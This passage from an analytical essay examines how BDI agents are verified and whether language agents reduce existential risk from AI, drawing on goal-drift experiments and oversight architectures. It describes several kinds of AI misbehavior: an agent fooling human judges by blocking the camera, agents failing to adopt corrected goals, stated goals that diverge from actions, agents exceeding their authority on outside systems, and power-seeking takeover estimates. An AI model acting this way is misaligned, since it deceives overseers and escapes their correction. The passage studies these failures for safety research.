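Other researchers have replaced the all-or-nothing assumptions with probabilities. Dennis and colleagues had hoped to prove, for example, that if sensor data and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, then in 97% of cases the agent never believes that it has reached a bad state. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes an agent based on Jason and a tool that automatically translates the agent's program into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The agent can also use this model while it is running to compare the likely consequences of its options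 before it picks one. The checker then does part of what an expected-utility calculation would do, and the agent has to wait for the result.

Recent work still uses the earlier tools. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a BDI agent for a robot's high-level decisions, partly because AJPF can check a GWENDOLEN program exhaustively before the robot starts work, without slowing the robot down later. Its sample property is that the agent will eventually *believe* it has reached its goal location, so the guarantee has the same form as in 2013. The paper also suggests translating such properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether the right properties are being checked. Research on testing also continues, and *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) uses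 simulation for this purpose.

A faster computer would shorten the satellite's 79-minute check considerably. It would help less with a larger agent, because each additional yes-or-no input can double the number of combinations at every step. The lane-changing car has 128 combinations, and an agent with 20 such inputs would have more than a million. The published results support exhaustive checking for a compact decision-making component with a few well-defined inputs, but not for a whole robot.

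### Checking a learned policy instead

Some policies are as easy to check as a BDI program. An exact policy for a 3-by-3 Tileworld is a table with 4,608 rows, and a short program can search every row for a forbidden action. For larger problems, developers often train a neural network, which turns sensor readings into an action through a long series of calculations with learned numbers.

Engineers can sometimes prove facts about a small neural network's inputs and outputs, for example that it never accelerates when the measured distance is below 20 meters. This is much harder when the input is a camera image, partly because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a car that is too close. The cruise-control property avoids the problem by referring to the belief `safe`. If a neural network supplies that belief, the difficulty remains in a part of the system that the proof doesn't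 cover.

A designer could get much of the same protection without a BDI agent by putting a simple rule between a learned policy and the car's controls to block acceleration unless a `safe` signal is on. A model checker could verify that rule however the policy worked inside, and the guarantee would be the same, with the same gap. For properties of this kind, the guarantee depends on a small, readable component having final control over the action.

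The BDI program has a clearer advantage when the designer cares about the reason for an action. In the lane-changing agent, overtaking is an explicit goal with its own plans, so she could use the checker to test whether the car ever moves right without that goal. A learned policy may also move right only to overtake, but unless someone can find the goal inside the network, she can only infer its reason from the traffic around the car when it moved.

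## Whether language-model agents inherit these properties

An engineer can find a BDI program's goals in its memory, but usually can't find a neural network's goals inside the network. A language agent combines the two designs, using a neural network to work out what to do and a surrounding program to store the agent's goals and plans as English sentences. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that this design makes advanced AI much safer.

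### Goals and plans in English

Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The program then does the following:

1. It records the agent's observations as sentences in a long list.
2. It asks a language model to score these memories for importance and pick out the relevant ones.
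3. It asks the model for general conclusions, for example about the agent's relationships, and adds them to the list.
4. Each day, it asks the model for a plan based on all this. The agent follows the plan but can revise it during the day.

One agent, Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the other residents for their votes. The sentences that such an agent stores work roughly like beliefs, desires and plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini said their argument only requires agents to behave as though they had these mental states.

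They claimed that the design eases three problems. The first is reward misspecification, in which designers reward something other than what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. The agent learned to flip the brick over instead. The owner of a language agent can write "put the red brick on top of the blue one", and the model does not count flipping the brick as success.

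In goal misgeneralization, a system does well in training but learns the wrong goal. Agents trained to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys kept collecting keys even when they had more than enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected a language agent to collect only the keys it needed, because it would understand that keys are a means to opening chests.

The remaining problem is that people often can't tell why a neural network produced a particular output. In a language agent, an overseer can read the goal and the plan. The model that writes the plan is still opaque, but "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" points out that we understand other people's reasons without understanding their neurons.

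### From 10 percent to 1 percent

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith estimated how likely humanity is to lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Assuming that somebody builds AGI, he multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lowered the first three and worked out two examples.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
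|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI that isn't | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The first probability falls because owners can state goals and restrictions in plain English. The second falls because fewer inputs should make such agents misbehave. The third falls because people or simpler AI systems can read a dangerous plan and stop it.

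The two philosophers concluded that the risk should fall by about a factor of ten. Neither example matches this, since the risk falls by a factor of about 200 in the first and about 5 in the second. The size of the reduction depends almost entirely on what number one assigns to "very substantially".

The estimate also depends on how many developers choose the design. Suppose that either all AGI systems are language agents or none are, and that the risk is still 10% if none are. Even if language agents were perfectly safe, the overall risk would fall to 1% only if there were a 90% chance that developers chose them, and to 0.05% only if that chance were 99.5%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected wide adoption because language agents are capable, easy to use and easy to understand. Developers later built many agents around language models, but they also changed how they train the models.

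### Objections to the 2023 argument

One reader of an online draft objected that stored text need not mean what it appears to mean. A program could store the opposite of every task and reverse it again before acting, so that "do not write a poem" would make the agent write one. The authors replied that anyone who knew how the program worked could translate its sentences. This reply works for the example because the reversal is in ordinary code. But in a language agent, a neural network also interprets the sentences, and nobody can tell how it interprets them by reading the code.

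A language model might also have goals of its own and secretly serve them through the plans it writes for an agent, such as a plan for a Valentine's Day party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent. The model's weights also don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by leaving notes in a memory that people can read.

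Another reader answered that a capable model could work out its situation. If a prompt lists the ideas the model would have tried first, with the reason each one failed, the model can infer that it is running in a loop. It also wouldn't need notes if it arrived at the same plan each time it saw a similar prompt. This is a good reply, and the original assumption no longer fits many agents, because developers train models to use tools and models are often told in the prompt that they are acting as agents.

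The paper suggested that, as a precaution, developers could improve an agent's memory and tools while keeping its model no more advanced than GPT-4, or have such a model grade every plan for danger and block those that fail. It also considered a situation unlike anything in the training data, in which an agent mining the seabed discovers an unknown intelligent species. It conceded that the agent might carry on mining, but suggested that a person might too.

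### Reinforcement learning inside the language agent

In 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treated agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, as the alternative to language agents. They recommended investing in language agents, perhaps with reinforcement learning for narrow skills. Critics predicted that developers would apply reinforcement learning to the language model itself, which could lead to more surprising actions and less readable reasoning.

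Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train the models that run agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes it as a way to improve a model's reasoning and planning. Reward misspecification can therefore occur during training, even if the owner later gives the agent a clear goal in English. The 2023 paper describes an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball and whose reward depended on human approval. It learned to fool the people judging it by holding its arm between the camera and the ball. A language model could pick up similar habits from flawed rewards and apply them to whatever task it gets.

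This removes one of the argument's main supports, but it doesn't show that written goals no longer work. A developer can also reward a model for following its instructions, though experiments would have to establish how well agents follow them.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured "goal drift", an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Their agents managed a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. The prompt gave each agent one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The stocks that served one goal didn't serve the other. The agents then received emails and news stories with arguments for the other goal, but no direct orders to change.

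They scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure:

$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks serving its goal in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. If the share drops from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. (A rise counts as 0.)

When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With emissions as the goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Simply stating the goal wasn't enough to prevent drift, but adding a few sentences to say that it was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

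A second experiment comes close to testing whether agents can tell means from ends. The agent's final goal was to minimize emissions, but its instructions were to maximize profits first, as a step toward that goal, until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to detect that this condition was met, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 rounds, which took more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents were generally better at buying low-emission stocks than at selling the others.

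These results partly support the claim about keys and chests. The best model mostly treated profit as a means, while the others often didn't, although the prompt explained the difference. In an AgentSpeak program, profit would be a subgoal on top of the agent's stack, and the interpreter would remove it when its plan finished, regardless of how many rounds the agent had spent on it.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with an equally long message repeating a single token, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction explained little. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their past behavior, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

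### Inheriting another agent's mistakes

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a more explicit prompt, all the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure.

They then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue the run for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the assigned goal. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, the record showed GPT-4o mini pursuing a temporary goal for 32 rounds and then failing to switch back fully. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently from this. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones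 they had inherited.

An agent that continues in this way does not persist out of commitment to its goal. It is like someone who finishes an inherited project without checking what it was for. Bratman's planner, by contrast, keeps a plan because somebody adopted it for a reason.

Another test is relevant to correction. After an agent had pursued profits for 15 rounds, the researchers changed the goal in its original instructions to minimizing emissions, without sending a message to announce the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted it, and the version of Claude that reasons before acting also did well.

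Some of these agents may not have noticed the edit. Even so, the result weakens the claim that an owner can control an agent by changing its written goal, because the agent's record of its past actions may lead it to keep pursuing the old one. The owner might also have to clear the record or tell the agent explicitly that its instructions have changed.

Agents also differed in whose instructions they followed. When the system prompt called for profits and a user's message called for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and the standard Claude usually followed the user. How often a model followed the system prompt didn't predict drift well, since Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the GPT models on this test but was prone to drift elsewhere.

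In a simulated emergency room, where agents only had to rank patients, most models recovered well from an inherited mistake, so the effect depends on the task. The experiments used only five or ten runs per condition, and all the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results can't establish how current agents behave. Menon and colleagues add that an agent that resists drift isn't necessarily safer, because it may also resist correction.

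### Does the written reasoning match what drives the behavior?

Reading an agent's plans helps an overseer only if the plans reflect what the agent will do. Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal at the end of a run, and had another model classify the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never stated the wrong goal. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, stated the wrong goal in a large majority of runs. In this setting, an overseer could have found much of the drift by asking, but nothing in the experiment rewarded an agent for hiding its goal.

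Menon and colleagues found that agents often drifted from their assigned goal while writing messages that agreed with it. This was partly because the prompt didn't state that the agent had to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held. Once the prompt made this explicit, GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently. Other models identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it fully, which an overseer who checked only their stated goals would have missed.

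A model's stated reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt hinted at a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes wrote a justification for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make the mistake when they tried similar prompts. The first reply is weak because the emails in the trading simulation are biased prompts, and any agent that reads messages or web pages will encounter others. The second is more relevant, but it concerns only one model and one kind of bias.

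*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers trained a separate program to identify the state of each square on the board from the model's internal activity, and its error rate was only 1.7%. The model wrote only moves, so it represented the board without describing it. An agent's written beliefs may likewise cover only part of what its model represents.

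Goldstein and Levinstein concluded that language models have robust internal representations, but left open whether they have the stable tendencies to act that beliefs and desires require. The 2023 argument depends on behavior being stable enough to predict from the agent's written beliefs, whether or not the agent really holds them. The program around a model may supply some of this stability by storing the goal and repeating it. The drift experiments suggest that repeating a goal helps the agent follow it but doesn't guarantee that it will.

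### When agents exceed their authority

In 2026, AI developers disclosed cases in which agents took actions no one had authorized, sometimes reaching other organizations' computer systems. These cases are relevant to the claim that owners can easily restrict an agent with a plain-English rule such as "do not harm humans".

A goal stated in English is appealing largely because it leaves the means open. But this also lets the agent choose means its owner never thought to forbid, just as a delivery robot with a free planner might disable its own receiver. A general rule against causing harm helps only if the model recognizes that the rule applies to its next step.

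The disclosures don't report how many times agents stayed within their limits, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. Written plans can still help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they lower Carlsmith's third probability only if somebody reads a dangerous plan before the agent has carried it out.

### A language model inside a BDI loop

Some researchers have combined BDI agents with language models instead of relying on the language model to stay committed. One method keeps the BDI interpreter in control and uses a language model for a step that ordinary BDI programs do badly. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes NatBDI, whose plan library consists of sentences in a restricted form of English. NatBDI selects a plan using language inference, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. A related system, ChatBDI, connects a language model to agents running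 on Jason.

A delivery robot of this kind might work as follows:

1. It observes that "a trolley is standing across the main doorway" and stores the sentence as a belief.
2. It acquires the goal of reaching the lab, and the interpreter looks up the plans for that goal.
3. One plan applies when "the main door is blocked". In Jason, the robot would need exactly the belief `blocked(main_door)`. Here, the language model judges that the stored sentence implies the condition.
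4. The interpreter adopts the plan and carries out its steps.

The robot can use observations that its programmer didn't anticipate, but its actions still come from plans that somebody wrote. The interpreter decides when an intention begins and ends, so a long record of past behavior can't gradually replace the goal. The weak point is the judgment in step 3. If the model mistakenly infers from "there is a trolley near the main door" that the door is blocked, the robot takes the wrong route, and checking its plans would not reveal why.

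### A BDI layer around a language model

In the opposite arrangement, the model generates plans and ordinary software determines what happens to them. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that looks after the electrical systems of a fleet of self-driving service vehicles.

1. A vehicle reports that it is overheating, and a goal manager creates a task to find out why.
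2. A language model suggests that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes to fetch detailed temperature data, run a simulation and, if the risk is too high, limit the vehicle's power and ask the operator to plan a service stop.
3. A verifier checks the explanation against known faults and the proposed actions against the operator's rules.
4. Another component turns the proposals into exact commands. A gateway checks these and runs the simulation, which can't affect the vehicle.
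5. If the predicted risk exceeds the limit, a supervisor program authorizes the reduction in power, which is reversible, and alerts the operator. If any check fails, the system does nothing to the vehicle and hands the case to a person.

Nowaczyk describes the layer in BDI terms. An adoption filter determines whether a proposal becomes an intention, a monitor checks whether circumstances still support it, and a reconsideration policy determines when to plan again. Once the system adopts a plan, it continues until something specific happens, such as new evidence or a failed check, even if the model's next answer is different.

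However, much of the protection comes from permissions. The agent has no tool for doing anything drastic to a vehicle. Like the delivery robot's short plan library, this limit doesn't depend on intentions. Commitment adds a fixed point at which software or a person can refuse a plan.

There are reasons to expect the vehicle agent to be reliable, but it is hypothetical, so its reliability has not been measured. A suitable test would be to run the same model in the trading simulation with and without the layer, compare the drift scores, and measure how often the layer blocks a purchase that serves the goal.

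### Telling a commitment from a label

A programmer can put the words "belief", "desire" and "intention" in a prompt without changing how the agent treats its plans. Pollack warned about this in the 1990s. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, worry instead that developers will discard these concepts as unnecessary. They survey machine-learning agents by matching each agent's parts to those of a BDI agent, and count a language agent's textual knowledge of the world as its beliefs. This makes the systems easier to compare, but it doesn't show that a stored plan constrains the agent.

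In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) used one set of formal definitions in two experiments. In the first, they gave the definitions to a language model and tested whether it could detect inconsistencies and describe mental states coherently. In the second, they connected the definitions to a reasoning program that stores an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions and acts on them. A model that did perfectly in the first experiment could still abandon its own plan at the next step of a task.

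*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which an intention has a target, a priority, a set of permitted behaviors, a condition for staying in force and a condition for ending. An intention can be dormant for a while and still count as a commitment. This suggests a practical way to test whether a stored intention is more than a label, which is to delete it and see whether the agent's later behavior changes.

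Many language agents lack some of these parts. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) examines an agent that reflects on its progress and then continues, backtracks or changes strategy. That resembles reconsideration, but the agent has no lasting record of its intentions and no explicit rules for continuing, suspending or abandoning them.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that stores intentions separately and keeps each one-time intention until it has issued the matching action or has evidence that the aim is already satisfied. If the agent has only proposed the action, the intention remains. If someone withdraws an intention, the program removes it. These rules are close to the ones Cohen and Levesque wanted for dropping intentions, in a form that a program can apply.

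However, the memory adds to what the agent would do anyway. A review step can suppress an action that the relevant intention no longer supports, but it can't reject an unrelated action just because no stored intention calls for it. Stored intentions therefore narrow the agent's choices less than Bratman's filter would. In the trading simulation, a stored intention to sell the high-emission stocks might fix the most common failure, because the program would keep the intention until the agent had issued the sale. The agent could still spend the proceeds on more of the same stocks, unless another part of the program checked each purchase against the goal.
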